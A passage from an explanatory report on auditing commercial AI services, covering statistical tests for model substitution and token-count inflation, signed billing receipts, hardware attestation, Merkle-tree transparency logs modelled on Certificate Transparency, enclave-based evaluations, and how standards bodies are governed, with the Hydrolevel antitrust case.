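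If nobody can tell the answers apart, most customers have lost little in quality, but they have still paid for a more expensive model than they got. Cai and colleagues also warn that small changes to a model may affect its safety or biases in ways that a test would miss.

Chen and colleagues looked for a different problem, where a provider runs the right model and counts tokens accurately but secretly makes the answers longer. Their audit adds a nudge towards length and measures how much longer the answers become, since a service that already pads its answers will lengthen them less. On four open models in the laboratory, the audit detected padding about 85% of the time and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest services. It flagged seven of 15 commercial services.

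At the laboratory's error rate, 15 honest services would produce less than one false flag on average, so seven flags are unlikely to be due to chance. That rate may not hold for commercial services, though, because the researchers could not inspect them to check which flags were right. A flag also doesn't establish motive, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens the answers, even if the provider made it to improve them.

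### Comparing the service with a copy of the model

An auditor with its own copy of the promised model can measure much smaller differences. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities are very sensitive to changes in the model. Cai and colleagues found that comparing the service's probabilities with those of a reference copy was the strongest test that used software alone. But even unmodified copies produce slightly different probabilities on different hardware. The test also requires the provider to release the probabilities, and in March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed, including Anthropic, released none.

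*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit a service that returns only text, using a copy of the promised model. The auditor sends 200 requests and uses the copy to calculate how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, some of which make all its answers more or less predictable. The auditor therefore adjusts for the overall level of surprise, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations above what is typical. The auditor flags the service if this count exceeds a limit, which is set by running the promised model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. In the main tests, the limit was five to eight of the 200 answers, depending on the model and the type of request.

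The table shows how often the audit detected a provider that claimed to run the open model Qwen3.8-27B but answered a tenth of requests with a different model. The researchers built these cases by mixing real answers from different models.

| What answered a tenth of the requests | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another company | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
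| A same-family model with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| The previous release, run by an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| The previous release, run by its developer | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the requests to 400 raised the 69% to 93%, but the 0% did not change. An auditor using this method could therefore miss a developer that sells its new model but serves the old one.

Among 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and for most it was below 1%. An auditor could reduce ordinary false alarms by repeating the audit before accusing anyone. Repetition would not help a service that adds its own standing instructions to each request and documents the practice. The audit flagged one such service 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. An auditor should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask the provider for an explanation.

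Each audit cost less than 16 cents in service fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. At that price, a consumer group could check every seller of an open model each week. The audit needs a copy of the model, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. A developer could use the method to check companies that resell its model, but an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation to audit the developer itself.

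### Testing the token count of visible text

Access to the model also helps with token counts. Customers can't determine the number of tokens from the text of an answer alone, because a model can split the same text in more than one way. For example, "Morocco" might be one token or three. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test to detect providers that report more tokens than the model generated.

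The auditor sends a request and receives the text and the reported count. It then uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text. Let $E_i$ be the reported count minus the estimate for answer number $i$. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at $M_0 = 1$:

$$M_i = M_{i-1}(1 + \lambda E_i).$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much each answer can move the score. If the provider is honest, the differences average zero, so the score does not tend to grow. The auditor flags the provider when the score passes 20. As long as $\lambda$ is small enough to keep the score from going negative, an honest provider has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that score, however long the audit lasts. An auditor can therefore check the score after every answer and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, a practice that would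 invalidate many ordinary statistical tests.

For one model, the researchers set $\lambda$ at 0.07. If each report were exactly one token too high, the score would grow by 7% per answer and pass 20 at the 45th. If each were three tokens too high, it would pass 20 at the 16th. Real answers vary, which slows the test down. In the experiments, the test flagged the misreporting providers after fewer than about 70 answers and flagged no honest provider in 150 audits of each of three models.

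Velasco and colleagues simulated the providers and used small open models. Their test also applies only to text the auditor can see, so it cannot check the hidden reasoning that often makes up most of the bill. It does work on old records. If customers have saved their answers and the reported counts, an auditor can check past bills even if the provider starts reporting honestly when the audit begins.

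### Making the provider prove a random sample

A provider that will not hand over its model can still let an auditor check its work. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider first publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, a short code that reveals nothing about the model but would expose any later attempt to swap in another. With every answer, the provider also sends a commitment to a record of the choices the model made while generating it.

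The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and identifies itself only after the answer arrives. The provider must then prove that its record of the request is consistent with the promised model, without disclosing the model. Since the provider cannot tell in advance which requests come from the auditor, it has to keep accurate records for all of them.

A fairly small sample is enough to catch regular cheating. Suppose a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, and the proof exposes a dishonest answer only 1% of the time. Each audited request has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, so auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching it. The sample size needed depends on how often the provider cheats, not on how many customers it has, so the same sample works for a service that handles billions of requests a day.

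In the experiments, individual checks detected more than 1% of substituted answers. They caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller model, and between 1.3% and 10.3% of those from a quantised version. No answer from the promised model failed, and Guo and colleagues used the spread of those results to estimate a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. They suggest auditing 3,000 requests a day and rejecting the provider if four or more fail. By their cautious calculation, a provider that cheats on a tenth of requests has at least a 30% chance of rejection on any day. If the days are independent, its chance of avoiding rejection for a month is about 1 in 44,000. An honest provider's chance of rejection on any day is at most 1 in 10 million.

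In a prototype that produced its proofs inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, keeping the records slowed the service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which matters little when the provider has to prove only a few thousand answers a day. Purely cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust that hardware but would require much more computation.

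The evidence on billing is thinner. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that overstating tokens is a special case of substituting a model, but they did not test this separately. Random sampling is also poorly suited to rare faults. If a bug like the one suspected in the chess case affected one request in 10,000, a day's sample of 3,000 would have about a 26% chance of including an affected request. The affected customers would notice much sooner. An auditor should therefore take complaints as well as draw random samples, and be able to demand a proof for any bill that looks wrong.

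### Receipts when several companies share the work

An agent's software may send its requests to a broker, which picks a provider for each one, and the customer gets a single bill for all of them. That bill can be wrong even if every receipt on it is genuine, because the broker might count one receipt twice and leave out another.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a system for auditing AI service bills. The customer signs an authorisation that limits models, tokens and spending. Whenever a request passes from one company to the next, such as from a broker to a provider, both sign a record of the handover. The provider then issues a signed receipt with the token counts. An auditor matches every request that a provider accepted to exactly one receipt, recalculates the charges and compares the total with the bill. Because both companies keep the handover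 record, a provider can show the auditor a request that the broker has left out.

In tests on five models, signing and record-keeping added 54 to 66 milliseconds to a typical request, and the system handled 94% to 107% as much traffic as it did without them. The figures above 100% reflect ordinary variation on shared machines. Providers can put off the slow work of producing proofs until someone asks for an audit. For a task with eight requests, this cut the delay to the customer from 1.2 seconds to less than 0.01 seconds.

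The researchers then tried to get false bills past the auditor. It rejected all 1,600 attempts and accepted all 100 honest bills. A system that only checked the signature on each record accepted the first false bill in all 100 trials. A simpler system that also matched handovers to receipts did as well as TokenProv on this test, so the matching probably provides most of the protection against dishonest brokers.

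TokenProv's guarantee holds only for the evidence that the auditor receives. When the agent's software, the broker and the provider all reported the same false information, the auditor accepted it in all 500 trials. The full design calls for proof that the promised model ran and used the stated number of tokens, but the proofs that Du and colleagues timed covered only a small part of this, mainly calculating charges from token counts. A signed receipt for the chess move would have established that OpenAI's system reported 466,818 tokens and kept anyone from changing the figure later, but it would not have ensured that the figure was correct.

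### Hardware that reports what it ran

Some recent chips have a protected area that the computer's owner cannot secretly alter. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying exactly which program and model it ran. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust defence against model substitution. In their test of a small model on one Nvidia chip, the protection reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 15% when the service handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use.

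The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. That is an improvement, since Nvidia has no obvious interest in how many tokens a particular customer pays for. But Guo and colleagues point out that this protection is available only on certain Nvidia graphics chips. Companies that run their models on other hardware, such as Google's chips, might have to redesign their systems at great expense.

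An attestation shows only that a particular program ran, so the chip will attest even to an approved program that miscounts. Someone who did not write the program therefore has to check that it counts correctly. The chip can then show that the provider is still using the version that passed.

### Whose evidence the auditor uses

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that token audits that rely on the provider's own evidence can miss large overstatements. Better statistics cannot fully solve this problem. Even an honest, independently paid auditor needs some evidence that is outside the control of the provider's billing department.

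An auditor needs evidence from outside the billing department, and how far outside depends on what the auditor is looking for. Records from another department may be enough to find a fault. The engineers who run a provider's servers usually know how long each request occupied a machine and roughly how fast the model was generating text. If the chess bill was a billing error, a routine comparison of their records with the invoices would probably have exposed it, because the larger count implied an implausibly high speed. A company could set up this comparison without giving outsiders access to its models, and an auditor could check that it runs and that someone follows up on discrepancies.

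Managers who want to deceive customers can give orders to both departments, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the company to detect fraud. It can buy the service under ordinary customers' names, which shows what customers receive but not how much hidden reasoning went into it. It can rerun a sample of requests on its own copy of the model, which can reveal substitution, but the second run may produce a different amount of reasoning from the first. It can also rely on attested chips, which can record what happened in the original run, provided that the auditor has approved the counting program.

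An auditor could begin with test purchases and internal comparisons, which are cheap, and use more expensive methods if these reveal something odd or if the sums are large. The initial contract should give the auditor the right to use the more expensive methods. Otherwise, it would have to ask for better evidence when the provider has the most reason to refuse.

### Fuel pumps and electricity meters

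Buyers of fuel and electricity have long faced a similar problem. A driver cannot see how much petrol flows through the hose, and the seller owns the pump. Most countries deal with this through legal metrology, the law governing measurement in trade. An outside authority, or a body it has approved, examines the design of a pump or meter before anyone may use it for trade. An authorised person also tests each instrument and seals the parts that could change its readings.

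Inspectors later return to petrol stations, run fuel into a can of known volume and compare the amount with the pump's display. In the United States, the usual permitted error for a pump in use is six cubic inches in five gallons, or about 0.5%. Electricity suppliers also own or manage the meters they bill from, but they may not freely adjust a sealed meter, and a customer who doubts the reading can usually have the meter tested.

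A fuel seller keeps its pump and often pays for the tests, but it can't decide on its own what counts as an accurate reading. AI providers could accept a similar arrangement without letting the auditor run any part of their business. An authority would examine the program that counts tokens, much as it examines the design of a pump. Attestation from the chip would reveal any change to the program, as a seal does on a pump. The inspector would check the count by sending test requests instead of filling a measuring can.

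Inspectors have also learned not to make their tests predictable. In 1998, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four men over petrol pumps with computer chips that overstated the amount delivered. The chips were accurate at five and ten gallons, the quantities inspectors normally used. An AI provider could treat well-known exam questions differently from other requests, so Guo and colleagues have the auditor pose as an ordinary customer until the answer has arrived.

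The comparison fails in one important respect. A litre is the same at every petrol station, and an inspector can measure it without the seller's help. But each AI developer decides how its models divide text into tokens, so tokens from different companies may not be equivalent, and a new model may divide the same text differently from the old one. An authority could solve this part of the problem by requiring each developer to publish its method.

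Hidden reasoning is harder to check than fuel from a pump because it has no agreed physical measure. The token count is exact, but it exists only inside the provider's system, so an inspector can't measure it independently. The same request may also produce 2,000 tokens of reasoning one time and 5,000 the next. Sun and colleagues tried to predict the amount of reasoning from the lengths of the request and the answer, using published examples from the open model DeepSeek-R1. Across four subjects, their best predictions came within 25% of the true figure in only 20% to 29% of cases, whereas a pump inspector works to half a percent.

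An AI provider counts the tokens it bills for and also designs the model that determines how many are used, whereas a fuel pump has no influence over how much fuel a car needs. The provider is more like a taxi driver. Many countries test and seal taximeters, but a sealed meter will record the distance correctly even if the driver takes the long way round. Passengers can follow the route on a map, but customers of AI services cannot see the reasoning they pay for. An approved and sealed token counter would therefore not protect them from a model that reasons for longer than it needs to. They would also need an enforceable limit on the charge for each request, or published comparisons of what different services charge for completing the same task.

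## Keeping audit logs that others can verify

Whoever controls the storage for a sealed token counter's readings could change them after a customer complains. Auditors therefore need an audit log, a time-ordered record of events that people can check later. An audit of an AI service involves three such logs.

| Log | What it records | Who adds to it | Who may read it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
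| Provider's | Requests, model versions, token counts, safety alerts | The provider's systems, automatically | The provider, the auditor (in confidence) and each customer (its own requests only) | The auditor, against outside evidence |
| Auditor's | Test plans, raw results, interviews, changes of mind | The audit team | The audit team, and its accreditor or a backchecker (in confidence) | The accreditor or backchecker |
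| Public | Reports, certificates, suspensions, withdrawals | Auditors and certifiers | Anyone | Anyone |

The audited company should not see the auditor's log during the audit, because it would learn the test questions and which records the auditor plans to sample. The auditor should be able to correct an entry but not delete the original. If the auditor downgraded a finding from "serious" to "minor" after a call from the client, someone checking the audit later could see both versions and ask why.

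Access rules alone cannot guarantee that an audit log stays unaltered, since the owner of a computer can usually rewrite the files on it. Cryptography lets outsiders detect such changes, though it can't prevent them.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, typically 32 bytes long, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a well-designed function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Someone who kept only the hash of an audit report can therefore tell whether the copy on a website today is the original.

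A provider could hash its whole log every hour and publish the result. But a customer who wanted to check one entry would then need a copy of the whole log, including other customers' records. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log of eight entries, it looks like this:

```
                     R
            /                 \
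         h1234               h5678
        /     \             /     \
      h12     h34         h56     h78
     /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The bottom row contains the hashes of the eight entries. The provider hashes $h_1$ and $h_2$ together to get $h_{12}$, and continues upwards to the root, $R$, the only hash it has to publish.

Suppose the third entry is the record of a customer's request, and the customer wants proof that the log includes it. The provider sends three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The customer hashes the record to get $h_3$ and then, writing $H$ for the hash function, calculates

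$$h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}), \qquad R = H(h_{1234}, h_{5678}).$$

If the hash computed in an inclusion proof matches the published root, the log includes that exact record. A provider that had altered or dropped the record would have to find substitute hashes that lead to the same root, which nobody knows how to do.

Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and the proof needs one more hash. A log of eight ($2^3$) entries needs three hashes. A log of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) entries needs 20, which take up 640 bytes, and a log of a billion entries needs 30.

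### Proving that a log has only grown

The root changes whenever someone adds an entry, so an auditor who kept yesterday's root needs another way to check that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. The operator can show this with a consistency proof. Suppose the log above had six entries yesterday, with the root $H(h_{1234}, h_{56})$. The operator sends $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. The auditor combines the first two and checks the result against yesterday's root, then uses all three to calculate today's. Because $h_{1234}$ and $h_{56}$ appear in both calculations, the first six entries must be the same. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a technical specification for such logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, shows that the number of hashes in a proof is at most one more than the number of levels, so 21 hashes are enough for about a million entries.

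An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. Suppose a certifier withdraws an AI company's certificate. The operator could show the regulator a log that includes the withdrawal and show buyers one that doesn't. If the operator only adds to each log, both will pass every consistency proof. The two roots differ, but nobody will notice unless the regulator and a buyer compare them. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, known as a split view, and leave the remedy to other work.

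One remedy is to have outside witnesses sign the roots. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one the witness signed. Readers then reject any root without enough signatures. If they require 10 signatures from a pool of 15 witnesses, two conflicting roots need 20 signatures in total, so at least five witnesses would have to break the rule and sign both. If readers required only eight, one dishonest witness could be enough to get both roots accepted.

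Witnesses do not read the entries, so they need no expertise in AI and can serve many kinds of log. Custodians already hold 15 small devices built for witnessing, but a single team operates the network. According to transparency.dev, more independent operators would make it stronger.

### How Certificate Transparency works for websites

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that its encryption key belongs to that web address. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* explains that browsers trusted several hundred authorities, and that any of them could vouch for any address. One careless authority could therefore endanger every site on the web.

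In July 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. In August, someone used one to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. By then DigiNotar had known about the break-in for more than a month. Its records did not cover all the false certificates, so nobody may ever know the full number. Cancelling DigiNotar's credentials disrupted Dutch car sales and customs clearance, because the government used them for its online services.

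Google, where Laurie worked, responded with a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency and launched the first log in 2013. An authority now submits each certificate to several logs before issuing it. Each log operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours according to the Certificate Transparency project. Google first wanted every certificate to carry a full inclusion proof, but settled for the timestamp because authorities would not accept the delay. As a result, a false certificate can be in use for up to twice the promised time, or about two days, before anyone can find it in a log.

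Chrome, Google's browser, requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. At least two separate operators must have issued the timestamps. Chrome rejects certificates that don't meet these requirements. It has enforced logging for certificates issued since May 2018, and Apple followed in October of that year.

The log operators include Google, Cloudflare and some certificate authorities, such as DigiCert and Let's Encrypt. An authority can therefore run a log that contains its own certificates. This conflict of interest does little harm, because Chrome requires a second operator and anyone can check the log. Google's position is more awkward because it runs logs, makes the most widely used browser and decides which logs that browser accepts. Mozilla also relies on Google's list for Firefox, although it may disqualify a log itself.

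Monitors read every new entry and alert the owners of the addresses concerned. Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* lists what the logs have revealed, including thousands of certificates that the American authority Symantec issued improperly and others that the Chinese authority WoSign backdated. Browsers later stopped trusting both authorities. In 2016 people also discovered a real split view. Izenpe, a Spanish authority, had accidentally signed two conflicting versions of its public log by using the log's signing key in a test system. It lost its status as a log operator.

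The logs are less useful when nobody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that outsiders alerted the company only a few days before it published the post in September. Cloudflare runs logs and sells monitoring to others, but it admitted that "We failed three times," according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, its filters were too crude to pick out the alerts that mattered, and it had never enabled alerts for some of its domains because there would have been too many. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone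 had misused the certificates.

### Who would do each job for AI

AI services could use the same design for two different purposes, with different people in each role.

| Role | Website certificates | Bills for AI services | AI audit reports and certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds entries | Certificate authority | AI provider | Auditor or certifier |
| Log operator | Google, Cloudflare and others | AI provider, with outside witnesses | At least two bodies, such as an accreditor and a university |
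| Monitor | Address owners and monitoring services | Customers' software and the billing auditor | Certifiers, researchers, journalists and competitors |
| Relying party | Person using the browser | Customer paying the bill | Buyer, insurer or regulator |
| Refuses what isn't logged | Browser | Customer's payment system | Large buyers and online marketplaces for AI services |

A provider can run its own billing log, because witnesses would expose any rewriting. The provider would publish a new root every few minutes and send each customer a signed receipt, followed by an inclusion proof. The customer's software could check these automatically and refuse to pay for any request missing from the log.

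Each certifier should watch the public log for certificates issued in its name, as domain owners do on the web. The log's operators would not need to judge the quality of reports, so they would need less expertise than auditors and have less power to abuse.

The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. Certificate Transparency became almost universal because a few browser makers could reject unlogged certificates for billions of people who had never heard of it. AI companies and their customers have no single program between them that could play the browser's role. A government could refuse to buy AI services whose certificates are not in the log, and a large cloud company could refuse to list them. Without such pressure, companies would probably log their good reports and leave out the bad ones.

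Auditors could make such omissions visible by adding a log entry when an audit begins, containing a hash of the scope, criteria and test plan. If the company then cancelled the audit or blocked the report, the log would show an audit that started and never finished. The hash would also reveal whether an auditor changed the criteria after seeing the results, because the published documents would no longer match it.

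An inclusion proof shows that a certifier issued a certificate, but the certifier may have withdrawn it since. *Transparency Logs*, by transparency.dev, points out that an ordinary log cannot prove that a search has returned every matching entry, so a buyer who searches for a withdrawal and finds none may have received an incomplete answer. Buyers' software can avoid this problem by downloading the whole public log, since AI audits will produce far fewer entries than web certificates do. Certifiers could also issue certificates that expire quickly. Website certificates are already moving in this direction, and Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, reports that their maximum lifetime will fall to 47 days in March 2029.

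### What a log cannot prove

"Lies can also be recorded in logs," as transparency.dev puts it. In the chess case, a Merkle log, like a signed receipt, would have preserved the suspect token count without showing whether it was right. Sun and colleagues similarly point out that if a provider deliberately overcharges by padding the hidden reasoning before it records the hashes, the log will preserve the padding.

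Even an honest authority can create a false entry. In October 2026, attackers took over the registries that manage web addresses for Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. They obtained 12 certificates for Google and YouTube addresses, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026). An authority usually checks that an applicant controls the address, and someone who controls the registry can pass that check. A later search of the logs identified 32 certificates connected with the hijacks, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*.

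A log may also be incomplete. A customer who holds a signed receipt for a request can prove that its entry is missing. But nobody outside an AI company has a receipt for what the company does with its own models. If the flawed monitoring system that METR tested at Anthropic had fed a Merkle log, the log would have omitted the relabelled traffic and still passed every check.

An auditor has to compare the log with something else, such as test purchases, server records or interviews with staff. The log makes these comparisons more useful because the company has committed to a version of events before it knows which events the auditor will examine. This works only if the company records events promptly, because a company that can wait a month before publishing a root hash can alter its records during that month.

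### Keeping secrets out of the log

A public root reveals nothing useful about the entries, but an inclusion proof contains the hashes of other entries, and a short entry is easy to guess from its hash. If an entry contained only a token count between 1 and 128,000, anyone with its hash could hash all 128,000 possibilities in under a second and find the match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. The result is a commitment, like those that conceal the model in some billing audits. When the auditor asks about an entry, the provider supplies the record and its random number, and the auditor checks that they produce the logged hash.

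Commitments also help with personal data, because a provider may have to delete that data but cannot delete entries from an append-only log. The provider can keep the customer's prompt in an ordinary database and log only the commitment. If it later deletes the prompt and the random number, the commitment stays in the log as a meaningless code, and every other proof still works. Nobody can audit the deleted record, so the provider should keep records for at least as long as customers can dispute a bill.

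A public log can leak information even if every audit record stays secret. Laurie and colleagues warn that people can search certificate logs for web addresses that are otherwise hard to find. Similarly, competitors could learn of an unreleased AI model from a log entry showing that an audit has started. The auditor could log the start as a commitment, without the company's name, and reveal the name after the launch or on a fixed date, whichever came first. Without the fixed date, a company that cancelled both the audit and the launch could keep the entry anonymous for ever.

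### Audits inside secure hardware

A commitment hides a record from the public, but the auditor must still see the record to check it. Sometimes a developer won't share its model, and an evaluator won't share its test questions because they may end up in the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

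Both sides can instead send their material to a chip's protected area, or enclave, whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Each side checks the chip's attestation before uploading anything. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and erases the rest.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with a public log. One enclave publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks that the model has the same hash and signs each answer. The customer can then tell that the answer came from the tested model, which an ordinary certificate cannot show.

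The researchers tried the audit on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Their enclave had no GPU, so running the model there was slow and expensive. The table compares this setup with the same model on other hardware.

| Hardware | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| The same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
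| Graphics chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip, mostly because of its slow processors. A test that uses a million tokens would cost $58 instead of $1.20, which few auditors would mind. Time is a bigger problem, since the same test would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues also had to store the model less precisely to fit it into the enclave. That version got 51.4% of the questions right on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the version on the graphics chip, so a customer would want to use a slightly different model from the one audited.

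Newer graphics chips have their own protected areas, which avoid most of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran large models on up to eight recent Nvidia chips with the protection on and off. The protection reduced output by about 1% to 3% with careful settings and by 30% to 40% with standard software settings, so a provider that complains of a large slowdown may have configured its system badly. It reduced training speed by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives similar figures for an earlier system, with a loss of under 7% for a small model and almost none for a larger one. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection can withstand an attack.

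Trask and colleagues carried out what they believe is the first audit of this kind to protect both a company's proprietary model and another organisation's secret test. They put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on a protected Nvidia chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, the think tank that Brundage co-founded, supplied encrypted prompts from a reserve that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons and self-harm. AVERI's staff then decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second set of private prompts. The researchers put the computing overhead at under 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it in the pilot.

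An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire against them. In this pilot, Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the statement about what the enclave was running. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google to confirm that Google could not see AVERI's questions. Some of Google's code also stayed secret. The plan was to let each side hide code that could use only approved functions that cannot send data out, but rewriting Google's software to fit this rule would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. An auditor with less goodwill towards Google could ask to run the enclave in another company's cloud and have a third party verify the chip's statement.

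Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and on reviewing each other's code. A standards body could reduce that work by approving one enclave program and one contract for everyone to use.

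## How a standards body is governed and funded

A standards body that approved one enclave program for AI audits would also decide which chips and cloud services auditors could use, and so which companies could sell to them. Such decisions make a standards body powerful even when its standards are voluntary.

If a body writes a standard for billing by the token, the people with votes decide whether it covers hidden reasoning and what counts as compliance, such as whether a meter may be wrong by 0.5% or by 5%. The body also decides who gets the testing work if the standard accepts results only from approved testers. After publication, someone has to settle questions that the text left open, such as whether a provider may bill for an answer that it generated and then discarded. A company that controls those decisions can change what the standard requires without amending the text.

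### ANSI's rules on due process

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) coordinates private standards in the United States. It accredits the organisations that write them and requires these organisations to follow its rules on due process.

| Requirement | What the standards body must do | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Let anyone whom the standard directly affects take part, without excessive fees or a duty to join an organisation | A closed group writing rules for its rivals |
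| Balance | Seek voters from different interests, such as producers, users and the general public | One interest outvoting the rest |
| Lack of dominance | Stop anyone from using superior strength to shut out other views | A large company steering a body in which it has few votes |
| Consensus | Get more than a bare majority, and try to resolve objections | A narrow majority ignoring a serious problem |
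| Appeals | Offer a fair and affordable way to challenge the procedure | Organisers breaking their own rules |

ANSI usually considers a safety standards committee balanced if no interest group holds more than a third of the votes. An AI safety committee of 15 could then have at most five developers. Approval commonly requires two-thirds of the votes, which would be ten here. The five developers would need five allies to pass a standard but only one to block it, so these rules make it harder for them to push through a bad standard than to prevent any standard from being adopted.

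Balanced membership may not prevent one group from dominating a committee. Five developers could write every draft and supply all the test data, while the consumer representative has little time to prepare. ANSI appeals are about procedure, so a committee that follows the rules can still adopt a standard that is technically wrong.

Openness is particularly difficult for AI standards because a committee cannot invite public comment on test questions it wants to keep out of training data. It could instead publish its method for choosing questions and release old questions once it stops using them.

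### How a competitor used an official interpretation

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how a company used a safety code against a rival. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit, published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest level visible in the gauge, since a boiler with too little water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a newer company, Hydrolevel, won an important McDonnell & Miller customer with a device that included a time delay.

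John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and the two helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. As usual, an ASME employee passed the letter to Hardin. Hardin wrote the answer and treated it as "unofficial", which let him reply without consulting the subcommittee. The employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery.

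According to the reply, a time delay would leave no assurance that the fuel would stop before the water became dangerously low. This was wrong, because a device mounted high enough can cut off the fuel in time even with a short delay. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. James, by then chairman of the subcommittee, suggested a paragraph for ASME's response. The response, sent in June 1972, conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but customers remained wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter and concluded that its officials had acted properly. His part became public in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued, and before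 the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The Court held ASME liable because James and Hardin had used the authority of its name, even though they had not been trying to benefit it. ASME argued that it should be liable only for acts it had approved. The Court replied that such a rule would encourage a standards body to know as little as possible about what its officials did. Three dissenting justices pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and feared that triple damages for one fraudulent answer could cripple a nonprofit. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

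An AI standards body would face similar questions. Suppose its standard requires a model's reasoning to be readable by people, and a newcomer's model reasons partly in a form nobody can read. A committee member employed by an established developer could arrange a letter declaring the newcomer's model non-compliant, and the developer's sales staff could show it to banks and hospitals the same day.

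A ban on judging your employer's competitors would have excluded James but not Hardin, who worked for an insurance company. Publicity would probably have helped more. An AI body could publish each question with the name of the person who asked it, and notify any company whose product it clearly concerns before answering. At least two people with no stake in the answer would then write it. If the answer was wrong, the body would send a correction to everyone who had received it. This process would be expensive for 20,000 questions a year, but the body could use it only for questions that affect a competitor's product.

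### A vote decided by recruits

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on a standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the most influential US code for electrical wiring. The code allowed builders to run wires through steel tubing, and Indian Head, which made plastic tubing, proposed allowing plastic as well. One of the association's expert panels approved the change, which then needed a simple majority of members present at the 1980 annual meeting.

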